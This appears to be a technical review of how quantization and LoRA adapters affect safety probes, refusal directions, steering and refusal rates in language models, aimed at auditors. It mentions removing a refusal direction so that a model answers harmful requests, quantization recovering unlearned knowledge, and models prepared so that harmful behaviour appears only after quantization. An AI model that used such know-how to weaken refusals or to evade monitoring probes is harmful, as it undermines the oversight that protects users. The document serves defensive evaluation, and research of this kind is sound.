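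Duan scored the probes by AUC, the area under a curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful request, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three harmful requests score 3, 2 and 1, and three harmless ones score 1.5, −1 and −2, the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

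Duan counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a large drop, and a probe whose AUC ended below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, loaded alongside | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
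| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization hardly affected the ranking. The first row combines 8-bit rounding with NF4, a 4-bit format designed for normally distributed weights, so it doesn't give a separate rate of large drops for NF4. That rate would be only 3% even if all seven large drops in the row came from NF4.

The gap between quantization and adapters is too large to be a sampling accident, and it appears in both models. The 2,520 cases are 504 settings, each measured with five probes that Duan trained on overlapping samples of the same data, so the exact percentages are less certain than they would be with 2,520 independent cases. The study included no GGUF files, so it supports only an indirect conclusion about Q4_K_M.

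This is consistent with the heavy losses in Duan's SAE experiment, which used cruder rounding and counted many weak features. A distinction such as harmful versus harmless produces a large difference in a model's activations, so a probe for it probably behaves more like a strong feature.

### Which probes did adapters damage?

Results varied widely by task. In the table, recall is the share of positive examples that a probe flags when it also wrongly flags 5% of negative ones.

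| Task | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.138 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.087 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.069 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.017 | 7.9% | 0% |

This table covers all the updates, and a third of its cases are quantizations, which caused only 16 large drops across all four tasks. At least 344 of the 360 large drops for personal information therefore came from the 420 cases with adapters. Since at least about 82% of the adapter cases had a large drop, an auditor should expect a privacy probe to fail on an adapted build unless a test shows otherwise.

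Duan suggests two reasons. First, personal information is a fine detail of the text, so the model may represent it in directions that training can easily move. Second, one of the three adapters was trained to remove personal information, which probably changed the activations the probe reads.

The refusal-compliance probe stayed accurate even when the adapter had been trained on refusals. But its labels describe the request, not the model's answer, so its accuracy shows that the model still distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, but not that it still refuses the unsafe ones.

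### Merged adapters and QLoRA

A 16-bit model should compute almost the same thing whether an adapter is loaded separately or merged into its weights, and Duan's results are consistent with this. The median difference in AUC between the two versions was zero, and only three of 720 pairs had a large drop in one version but not the other. An auditor can therefore test whichever version is more convenient, provided nobody quantized the model after the merge, a case Duan did not test.

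QLoRA had the highest rate of large drops, which Duan attributes to combining adaptation with a quantized base. But the only QLoRA adapter was trained on safety data, whereas the LoRA figures average over adapters for general instructions, safety and privacy. The training data could explain part of the difference, since harmfulness probes lost much more under safety training than under privacy training. Comparing QLoRA with the safety LoRA alone would show how much of the difference comes from the quantized base.

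### Repairing a probe without new labels

When a probe fails, the model may have lost the information or may represent it in a different direction. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases. The new probes typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC, so the models had kept most of the information.

Duan then repaired the old probes without labels. The method runs the same prompts through both models and fits a matrix *A* that maps each updated activation *x*′ as closely as possible to the original *x*. The old probe then takes *Ax*′ as input instead of *x*′, and its weights stay the same.

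Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. For personal information, it brought the AUC back to 0.853–0.861, against 0.855 on the original model. The repair failed when Duan shuffled the pairs of activations or used a random rotation, so it depends on matching each prompt's activations in the two models.

A repair only had to recover half the lost AUC or reach 0.70, which is a lenient standard. The results for personal information and harmful requests were much better than this standard required. The method suits an auditor who has both the published checkpoint and the deployed build, but someone has to fit a new matrix for every adapter and layer and install it wherever the probe runs.

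Another option is to train a new probe on the deployed build. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on 4-bit models reached an AUC of up to 0.998 on a standard set of true and false answers. This is good evidence that probes can work on quantized models, but the paper has no full-precision comparison and doesn't test whether an existing probe transfers to a quantized build.

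### How AUC can miss a shift in scores

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In the earlier example, suppose the alarm sounds for any score above 0. It catches all three harmful requests, with one false alarm. If an update then lowers every score by 2.5, the harmful requests score 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and the harmless ones −1, −3.5 and −4.5. The AUC is still 8/9, but the alarm now misses two of the three harmful requests.

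Varshney (2026) shows this with artificial data in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*. Shifting all the scores by the same amount reduced accuracy at a fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550, barely better than guessing, while the AUC stayed at 0.804. Choosing a new threshold brought accuracy back to 0.719.

In other runs, Varshney weakened the signal that the probe reads but not the surrounding noise. This did lower the AUC, to 0.670 in the worst case, and a new threshold recovered little of the lost accuracy. The auditor can distinguish a shift from a weaker signal by running the same prompts through both models and fitting a line that predicts the new scores from the old ones. A slope near 1 with a changed intercept indicates a shift, and a slope well below 1 indicates a weaker signal.

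Quantization could plausibly shift a probe's scores uniformly. If rounding moves the average activation by a vector Δ, it moves the average score of a probe with weights *w* by *w*·Δ. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) found that the average activation in two models with about 2 billion parameters moved by 7–11% of its length under NF4 and by 2–3% under INT8. The effect on a probe depends on how closely Δ lines up with *w*, so it could range from negligible to serious.

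Duan's quantization result therefore shows that the probes still ranked prompts well, but not whether their original thresholds still worked. A probe whose scores had all shifted by the same large amount would have counted as undamaged. The recall figures don't answer this either, because such a shift doesn't change recall at a 5% false-alarm rate if the threshold is chosen again from the new scores. Duan also recorded calibration error, which a shift would change, but the results for each type of update cover only AUC. An auditor who relies on a fixed threshold therefore needs to check it on the deployed build.

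### A threshold failure in fine-tuned models

Such a failure has occurred in models fine-tuned on harmless data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They then applied the probes unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions, most of them made with LoRA. The fine-tuning data were general instructions, programming tasks, school mathematics and medical questions.

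The team read each prompt at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins. They counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions.

| | Last token of the request | Last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest AUC in any version | 0.9987 | 0.981 |
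| Median separation kept, refusal weakened | 103% | 38% |
| Median separation kept, refusal not weakened | 101% | 87% |
| Harmful requests missed at the old threshold, refusal weakened | at most 3% | median 39% |

Separation is the distance between the average harmful and harmless scores, divided by the spread within each group. At the end of the template, the harmful requests' scores moved towards the harmless side, while the harmless requests' scores didn't move. The ranking remained almost perfect, but many harmful requests fell below the old threshold. AUC doesn't change when all scores shift equally, and it changed very little here, even though only one group moved.

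Duan also read the last token of the prompt but found much larger losses of AUC. The difference may come from the test prompts. Cao and colleagues used requests that the original probes separated almost perfectly, whereas Duan's harmfulness probes started at an AUC of 0.946. If the scores in each group follow a normal curve of the same width, that AUC corresponds to a separation of about 2.3 standard deviations. If only 38% of the separation remains, it falls to 0.9 and the AUC falls to 0.73. With a starting separation of 8, the same proportional loss leaves an AUC of 0.98. An auditor who tests a probe only on easy examples could therefore miss a large loss of separation.

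For an adapted build, a harmfulness probe is safer at the last token of the request, which also avoids problems with changes to the end of the chat template. But the signal at the end of the template predicted behaviour better. Versions whose separation shrank more there answered more harmful requests, with a rank correlation of −0.87. Separation at the last token of the request had almost no relation to whether the model refused.

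### Estimating a refusal direction

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared refusal directions before and after compression, using a method from Arditi and colleagues. From 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, they computed a candidate direction at every layer and at each template token after the instruction. They tested the candidates on 32 more prompts of each kind and kept the one that worked best. Removing a good candidate makes the model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

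They applied this procedure to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compressed copies of both. In the quantized copies, the best candidate came from the same layer and token position as in the originals. Its cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.996 for Llama 2 under both INT8 and AWQ. For Llama 3, it was 0.99 under INT8 and 0.994 under AWQ. In copies with half the weights pruned, the similarity ranged from 0.34 to 0.90.

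They conclude that quantization preserves the refusal mechanism better than pruning does. Part of the difference may come from how they compared the directions. In most pruned copies, the best candidate direction came from a different token position, and directions at different positions can differ even within one model. The only pruned copy whose layer and position both stayed the same had the highest cosine similarity, 0.90.

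The AWQ figures may not apply to 4-bit files either, because the paper gives a compression rate of 50% for every method, which would mean 8 bits per weight for a 16-bit model.

### How similar are two estimates of the same direction?

A cosine of 0.996 is far above chance, since two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. To judge whether the direction has changed, the auditor also needs the noise floor, which is the average cosine between directions estimated on the same model from different sets of prompts. The noise floor is below 1 because a direction estimated from a limited set of prompts contains sampling error.

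Varshney derives the floor from four quantities:

- *n*, the number of prompts per class;
- *d*, the number of entries in each activation;
- δ, the distance between the true averages for harmful and harmless prompts;
- σ, the standard deviation of each entry within a class.

The class separation is ρ = δ/σ. To estimate the floor, the auditor splits the prompts in half and computes a direction from each half.

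Each half has *n*/2 prompts per class, so an entry of one class average has a sampling variance of 2σ²/*n*. Subtracting the other class average doubles this to 4σ²/*n*, and over all *d* entries the total is 4*d*σ²/*n*. The squared length of each estimate is therefore about δ² + 4*d*σ²/*n*. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average in the dot product, which is about δ². Dividing the dot product by the squared length gives

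expected cosine ≈ δ² / (δ² + 4*d*σ²/*n*) = 1/(1 + 4/*k*), where *k* = *n*ρ²/*d*.

Varshney measured the class separation in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1,536 entries per activation, and found values from 33 to 61 depending on the layer. With 256 prompts per class and the largest separation, 61.33,

*k* = 256 × 61.33² / 1,536 ≈ 627, and 1/(1 + 4/627) ≈ 0.994.

Estimates from the two halves of this prompt set would therefore have an average cosine of about 0.994. At all six layers Varshney tested, the formula's result was within 0.001 of the cosine measured by splitting the prompts.

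Other studies have found lower agreement. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), directions from small random subsets of the prompts had an average cosine of 0.96 with a reference direction and a minimum of 0.90. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) repeatedly resampled its prompts and found cosines above 0.9 for most models, but only 0.7–0.8 in the early and middle layers of further-trained versions of Qwen3-8B. An auditor therefore has to measure the floor for the model and layer in question.

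### Is 0.996 high enough?

How the effect of quantization compares with the effect of using new prompts depends on the number of prompts. If Llama 2, with 4,096 entries per activation, had the same class separation as Qwen, the floor would be 0.958 with 100 prompts per class and 0.996 with 1,024. If the cosine between the original and quantized directions were 0.996, quantization would have changed the estimate much less than a new set of 100 prompts per class would, and about as much as a new set of 1,024 per class.

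Chhabra and Khalili report using 128 prompts per class for their result, although Varshney describes the number as unreported. The class separation in Llama is missing, and Varshney suggests two ways to estimate it from the Qwen value. One assumes the same total separation, 61.33. The other assumes the same separation per entry, which gives a total of 100.16 because Llama is wider. With 128 prompts per class, the formula gives floors of 0.967 and 0.987, respectively.

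These floors apply to estimates from 64 prompts per class, because the formula splits the set in half. For two separate sets of 128, the 4 in the formula becomes a 2, and the floors rise to 0.983 and 0.994. Llama 2's 0.996 is above all of these floors, so quantization probably changed the direction less than choosing new prompts would have. Llama 3's 0.99 under INT8 is harder to judge because it falls between 0.983 and 0.994. These comparisons assume that Llama separates the classes about as well as a much smaller Qwen model does.

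A cosine above the floor doesn't show that the direction is unchanged. Chhabra and Khalili used the same prompts before and after quantization, so both estimates share most of their sampling error, and the cosine would be almost exactly 1 if quantization had no effect. The floor is useful for judging whether a change is larger or smaller than the auditor's existing uncertainty about the direction.

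### Varshney's test at 8 and 4 bits

Varshney then tested the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 89 prompts per class and simulated rounding of the weights. Rounding adds errors that vary from prompt to prompt, which could make the estimate noisier without rotating the true direction. Varshney therefore measured the noise floor within each quantized model by splitting the prompts in half 200 times.

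| | Cosine with the 16-bit direction | Floor inside the quantized model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 0.9999 | 0.9827 | Within noise |
| INT4 | 0.9647 | 0.9803 | Rotated |

Varshney reported a rotation only if the cosine was below the floor by more than twice the standard deviation of the splits. At INT4 the standard deviation was 0.0052, so the cosine had to be below 0.9699, and it was. Sampling noise in the INT4 model is therefore unlikely to explain the low cosine. This rule can't detect small rotations, so the INT8 result means only that Varshney found no rotation. Showing that two directions are the same for practical purposes requires an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance.

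This result comes from one small model with simulated rounding, and the size of the rotation may be quite different in a 70-billion-parameter model or a Q4_K_M file. A detectable rotation may also have little practical effect. A cosine of 0.9647 is an angle of about 15 degrees, and if the INT4 model's refusal signal lay entirely along its new direction, removing the old direction would still remove 0.9647², or 93%, of it. To find out whether the remaining 7% matters, the auditor has to intervene on the model and look at its answers.

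### Do full-precision directions steer quantized models?

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, or removing one, while it runs. Most studies of steering on quantized models estimate a new direction in each model. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) did this for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters at 16 bits, INT8 and NF4. The INT8 vectors had cosine similarities of 0.989–0.998 with the 16-bit ones, and the NF4 vectors had similarities of 0.945–0.990. Llama-3.1-8B's vectors changed most. The study doesn't report a noise floor, but its vectors are public, so anyone could compute one by comparing the 16-bit vectors across the five fresh sets of examples drawn for each model.

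Steering can also reduce a model's general ability. Bhandari and Wade made three of the models more positive or negative by the same amount at each precision, then measured how much accuracy they lost on school mathematics. On average, the loss was 1.0 percentage point smaller at INT8 than at 16 bits, with a 90% interval from 2.6 points smaller to 0.7 points larger. At NF4, the interval was too wide to support a conclusion. These results show that steering works on quantized models, but Bhandari and Wade left it to later research to test whether the original vectors still work.

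Makarov tested this by steering toxicity in Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations on 2,000 non-toxic and 2,000 toxic comments. More elaborate versions grouped the activations into clusters and pushed each token in a direction that depended on the nearest clusters. Makarov applied each version to the NF4 models in two forms, one estimated on the 16-bit model and one estimated again on the NF4 model.

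The plain vector worked about equally well in both forms, and so did two of the three cluster versions. None of the differences in toxicity was statistically significant, though a real difference could have gone undetected. Based on the confidence intervals, the old directions could leave more toxicity than the new ones, but the extra is at most 14% of what the plain vector leaves. On 16-bit Gemma at the highest strength in this comparison, the plain vector cut the average toxicity score from 0.167 to 0.025, and 14% of 0.025 is only 0.0035.

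Quantization moved the directions slightly. For one form of the plain vector, the cosine between the 16-bit and quantized versions was 0.993–0.996 at NF4 and at least 0.9998 at INT8. The NF4 shift was two to four times the shift Makarov got at 16 bits by changing the random seed or dropping a fifth of the comments, and at most about 1.5 times the estimated shift from using entirely new comments. So a direction can move measurably and still steer the model almost as well.

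There is less evidence about refusal directions. Varshney applied refusal directions from the 16-bit models to the quantized Qwen models and collected 45,000 answers, but withheld the refusal rates because nobody had checked the automatic classifier against human judgement. Varshney did report that removing the direction greatly reduced refusals at every bit-width, an effect probably too large for classifier errors to explain. It is still unknown whether the 16-bit direction works slightly less well at 4 bits.

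Chhabra and Khalili edited one layer's weights in pruned models to strengthen the original model's refusal direction, and most attacks then succeeded less often. In one pruned copy of Llama 2, the number of plain harmful requests that succeeded fell by 41%, from 17 in 100 to about 10. The original direction apparently still had an effect even when its cosine similarity with the pruned model's best direction was only 0.35. Each test used only 100 prompts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

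The right steering strength may change even if the direction stays the same. In Bhandari and Wade's sentiment tests, quantized models needed 0.74 to 1.12 times the 16-bit strength for the same effect. This difference matters most for behaviours where the range of safe strengths is narrow. When the study used steering to shorten reasoning, answers became at most 12–30% shorter, depending on the model, and a slightly higher strength produced no text at all. Quantization left this pattern largely unchanged, but Mistral-7B had a margin of only about one step on the study's scale of strengths. A strength chosen near the limit on the published checkpoint is therefore risky on a quantized build.

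These steering tests don't cover models with adapters, for which a fixed direction is probably less reliable. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, estimated the refusal direction repeatedly while fine-tuning Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 on reasoning problems and general conversations. The direction moved steadily away from the original, fastest during the first pass through the data, and always moved strongly in the layers near the output. Penalising changes in the activations along the original direction reduced both this movement and the loss of refusals. Even short fine-tuning is therefore a reason to re-estimate the direction on the adapted build before using it to steer.

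## Can behaviour change when quality scores and internal measurements do not?

A quantized build can keep its scores on ordinary tasks and almost the same refusal direction, yet refuse far fewer harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found this in several small models, mostly in AWQ and GPTQ copies. A change of software may explain some of the drop in refusals, and a better-controlled study found smaller changes, both up and down. Even so, an auditor can't infer from a stable refusal direction that refusals are stable.

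### Kadadekar's comparison of 51 builds

Kadadekar tested six models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters: Phi-2, Mistral-7B, two Llama 3.2 models and two Qwen2.5 models. The tests covered 40 GGUF, five AWQ and six GPTQ builds of these models. Six of the GGUF builds served as baselines for the other 45 builds.

Each build received 735 prompts for ordinary tasks such as summaries and code, and 468 safety prompts covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias. The main quality measure was BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer. Kadadekar looked for builds whose quality fell by no more than 2 points while refusals fell by at least 10 percentage points. Nine builds qualified, and a tenth narrowly exceeded the quality limit with a fall of 2.12 points.

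The paper's refusal figures match those from a keyword test that looks for about 15 typical refusal phrases. The Banterhearts research project published working reports on the same 51 builds. For eight of the ten builds, its *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) also gives the change in refusals as measured by an AI judge, Gemma 3 12B.

| Build | BERTScore | Refusals, keyword test | Refusals, AI judge |
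|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Phi-2 GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Mistral-7B AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | – |
| Mistral-7B GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-7B Q2_K (near miss) | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |

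The judge's scores confirm large losses in the Llama and Phi-2 copies made with AWQ and GPTQ. The three GGUF builds look much less alarming on these scores, since none lost as much as 10 points. The keyword test misses refusals in unusual wording. For Mistral-7B at Q8_0, it counted refusals to only 24% of harmful requests, compared with 91% by the judge. *Conclusive Report 134-137*, from the same project, found that automated classifiers and AI judges agreed barely more often than chance would produce on one set of harmful requests.

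Kadadekar also had Claude Sonnet 4 label 11,470 answers. It agreed with Gemma on 89.9% of them, and Kadadekar reports that none of the ten builds changed category. This doesn't strengthen the evidence for the three GGUF cases. Their losses were below the 10-point limit under Gemma's labels, so their category must be based on the keyword test, which a second judge can't change.

### Results by format

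Kadadekar then decided which builds to reject, using all the safety tests.

| Format | Builds tested | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 3 |
| AWQ | 5 | 4 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 5 |

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) traces the Q4_K_M rejection to Phi-2's truthfulness score, which changed by +11 points, and not to refusals. The truthfulness test had only 50 questions, and the report estimates that it could reliably detect only changes of about 28 points or more. Llama-3.2-3B came closest to a rejection over refusals. Its refusal rate fell by exactly 10 points on the keyword test at Q4_K_M, but the judge counted 100% refusals both before and after. Across all six Q4_K_M builds, the refusal rate measured by the judge never changed by more than 2.7 points.

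Quality scores were a poor guide to safety. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures. In every pair, the two measures rose and fell together in some models but moved in opposite directions in others. Most of these correlations rest on fewer than ten builds per model, so the builds that kept their quality but lost their refusals are stronger evidence.

The wording of refusals was more informative. Builds that refused less often tended to open their refusals in more varied ways. A score based on four such features flagged all ten builds in the table and rated 23 of the 45 as low risk. But Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cut-offs using the same 45 builds, so the score could do worse on new ones.

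### Did more than the precision change?

Llama-3.2-1B gained over 8 points on BERTScore in both of its 4-bit copies. Its ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, rose by 26 points with AWQ and 27 with GPTQ. Rounding seldom improves a model that much, so something else may have changed.

Banterhearts suggests that the copies scored higher because they wrote long, fluent answers to harmful requests instead of short refusals. This can explain little of the gain, because the quality prompts were ordinary tasks. A difference in software is a more plausible explanation, since the GGUF builds, including all the baselines, ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers. Kadadekar's paper names the tools but doesn't list this difference among its limitations, whereas Banterhearts does and acknowledges that it may have contributed to the gaps in behaviour.

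The four smaller models had 16-bit baselines, but the two 7B models had Q8_0 baselines because Ollama offered no 16-bit version of them. Therefore, none of the AWQ or GPTQ results comes from a comparison with the 16-bit model in the same program.

According to Banterhearts, every format of a model received the same prompt template. Only the token IDs could confirm this, because Ollama can apply a different template from the one in the model's files, as it did with Gemma 4. After GPTQ, Phi-2's most common opening on harmful requests changed from an apology to "answer 1 research and identify". The new opening reads like the continuation of a worksheet, which suggests a missing chat template, although severe rounding damage might also cause it.

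Software can't explain all of the differences in refusal rates. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B both ran in Transformers, but the judge found that the AWQ copy refused 75.5% of harmful requests and the GPTQ copy 62.3%. The quantization method probably accounts for that gap. Running the 16-bit models in Transformers on the same prompts would show how much of the remaining loss comes from quantization.

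### Kaya's comparison within one program

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, made the comparison that Kadadekar's study lacks. Kaya converted three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and compared each build with the 16-bit original in the same program. In one of the two main tests, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request and recorded whether the model continued it. In the other, the model wrote full replies to 400 jailbreak prompts.

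Two of the standard 4-bit builds changed in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content in 24.2% of the started replies, up from 18.0%. Kaya's own labels gave a larger increase of 19.4 points, with a wide interval from 6 to 33. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreaks, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

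With 8-bit builds, the verdict on the started replies changed for 3–10% of prompts, but the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out, and no overall rate changed significantly. Finding a few prompts that a quantized build now answers therefore does not show that it refuses less overall.

Kadadekar found that Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell by more than 20 points under both AWQ and GPTQ, but Kaya's results make this look less like a general property of those methods. In Kaya's jailbreak test, an AWQ copy of the same model complied about as often as the original, and a GPTQ copy complied 5.2 points less often. Kaya used different prompts and conversion software, so this isn't a direct replication. Q4_K_M did well in both studies. Kaya tested Q4_K_M versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, each on the test where that model's standard 4-bit build had changed, and found no significant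 change in either.

To test whether the size of the rounding error explains the changes, Kaya computed the error *E* in each weight matrix *W* and built models with other errors. Some had *E* rescaled or with its sign reversed. Six had random errors of the same size, made by shuffling *E* or replacing it with noise. The table shows the change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points.

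| Weights used | Qwen2.5-3B, started replies | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| *W* + ½*E* | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Actual 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| *W* + 2*E* | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| *W* − *E* | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The effect grew with the error and appeared to reverse when Kaya reversed the error's sign, although neither reversed result was significant on its own. Random errors had almost no effect on average, but individual ones changed Llama's result by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. So the particular pattern of errors matters, and bits per weight can't predict the result. The half-error Llama is the clearest case of a hidden change, because it complied significantly less often while the probabilities it gave to ordinary text barely changed.

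### How can the refusal direction stay the same?

Kadadekar estimated the refusal direction in all 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, and in each one it had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the 16-bit direction. This includes the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate fell 44 points as scored by the judge. Kadadekar did not run this test on the GGUF builds.

One possible reason is that the two comparisons had different baselines. Kadadekar took the internal measurements on Hugging Face copies of the models at every precision, but compared refusals with baselines in Ollama. If a template or software difference caused some of the lost refusals, the internal measurements would not show it.

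The direction can also stay the same when quantization does reduce refusals. Suppose harmful prompts score 6 on average along the refusal direction, harmless ones average 0, and the later layers produce a refusal when the score is above 3. The table gives three ways a typical harmful prompt could stop triggering a refusal.

| What changed | Harmful average | Harmless average | Score needed to refuse | Cosine with original |
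|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| The signal became weaker | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| All scores shifted | 2 | −4 | 3 | 1 |
| Later layers respond less | 6 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

The cosine ignores the length of the refusal direction, so it stays at 1 when the signal weakens. If all the scores shift by the same amount, the shift cancels out of the difference between the two averages, so even the length stays the same. A change in the later layers doesn't affect the measurement.

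Kadadekar left the strength of the signal to future work. Kaya came closer to testing it by measuring each prompt's score along the 16-bit model's refusal direction, which would reveal either a weaker signal or a shift. The scores moved as expected in both models that had changed, falling by 0.80 in Qwen2.5-3B and rising by 0.13 in Llama-3.2-3B. But they also moved in builds that behaved normally. One random error lowered Qwen's score by 0.66 without making the model significantly more compliant. In the standard 4-bit Qwen build, the score fell even further, by 1.42, on the jailbreak prompts, where the build's behaviour didn't change significantly. The score therefore predicts refusals poorly, at least in these two models.

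That makes a change elsewhere in the network more likely, but neither study tested for one directly. Repeating Zhou and colleagues' activation-copying experiment with harmful requests would show whether the quantized model's later layers still turn the original activations into a refusal.

The cosine may also be too insensitive. A value of 0.97 allows an angle of up to 14 degrees, and Kadadekar gives no noise floor to compare it with. The cosine also describes an average over many prompts, while refusals can be lost on the few prompts where the model was nearly undecided. None of the three other internal measures Kadadekar tried separated the dangerous builds from the rest. For example, the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true of builds that kept their refusals.

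### Truthfulness and reasoning

Kadadekar's truthfulness test was too small to be useful. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested two Qwen3 models at several precisions, using larger question sets. The table gives their 16-bit and INT4 results as percentages. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions and GPQA tests expert-level science. The SORRY-Bench figure is the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled.

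| Test | Qwen3-4B, 16-bit | Qwen3-4B, INT4 | Qwen3-1.7B, 16-bit | Qwen3-1.7B, INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 51.5 | 51.9 | 45.9 | 48.8 |
| GPQA | 37.3 | 35.7 | 31.0 | 25.9 |
| SORRY-Bench | 14.7 | 19.0 | 56.7 | 77.6 |

With 300 prompts per test, the 4B model's changes in this table are all small enough to be due to chance. Its compliance with requests to deceive rose more clearly, from 42.7% to 53.7%.

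The 1.7B model's truthfulness score was misleading at INT4, because it rose while the model got much worse at writing. The model's success rate on programming problems fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, and 42% of its answers to the unsafe requests were too repetitive to count as coherent, compared with 3% at 16 bits. TruthfulQA didn't measure this decline because it compares the probabilities of fixed answers and never requires the model to write one. The incoherent replies also make the SORRY-Bench increase hard to interpret.

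### Larger models and studies that found little change

Other studies also disagree about refusals. Kaya cites Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, among the work that found either little change at 4 bits or, in some models, more refusals. Kaya also describes an audit of 66 quantized builds in which no method was consistently the safest. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reviews evidence that compression can either weaken or strengthen refusals. Such disagreement is expected if the outcome depends on each build's rounding errors.

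There is less evidence on larger models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites a finding that larger models behave more consistently across quantization methods. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (2025), Chang, Zhang and colleagues studied models with 7 to 70 billion parameters at 3 to 4 bits. Different methods tended to do the most damage on the same texts (average correlation 0.82). The study measured errors on web text, not refusals, but it gives reason to doubt that a large model with a good average score still behaves the same on every kind of prompt after quantization.

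In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested how compressing the attention cache affects refusals in 11 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. They found no bit-width that was safe for every model. These results apply only indirectly to quantized weights.

Their results for Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, show that a steady refusal rate can hide changes on individual prompts. The model refused 120 of 320 harmful requests with a 16-bit cache and 123 with a 4-bit cache. But at 4 bits it answered about 19 of the requests it had refused at 16 bits, and refused about 22 that it had answered. Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, lost almost none of its refusals at 4 bits.

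Quantization can also undo a developer's attempt to remove knowledge from a model. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a study in which quantized models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that training had removed. Someone can also prepare a model so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantization.

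## How can an auditor test whether a finding holds on a particular build?

Quantization affects builds so differently that an auditor has to test the specific file in question. Suppose the auditor has found a refusal direction *r* at layer 14 of a 16-bit instruct model, and a user runs a third party's Q4_K_M copy. Saying that the finding "holds" on the copy could mean three things, and each needs its own test.

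| Claim about the copy | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It has a similar refusal direction | Estimate the direction again from the same prompts and compare it with *r* | A cosine clearly below the noise floor, or poor separation of new prompts |
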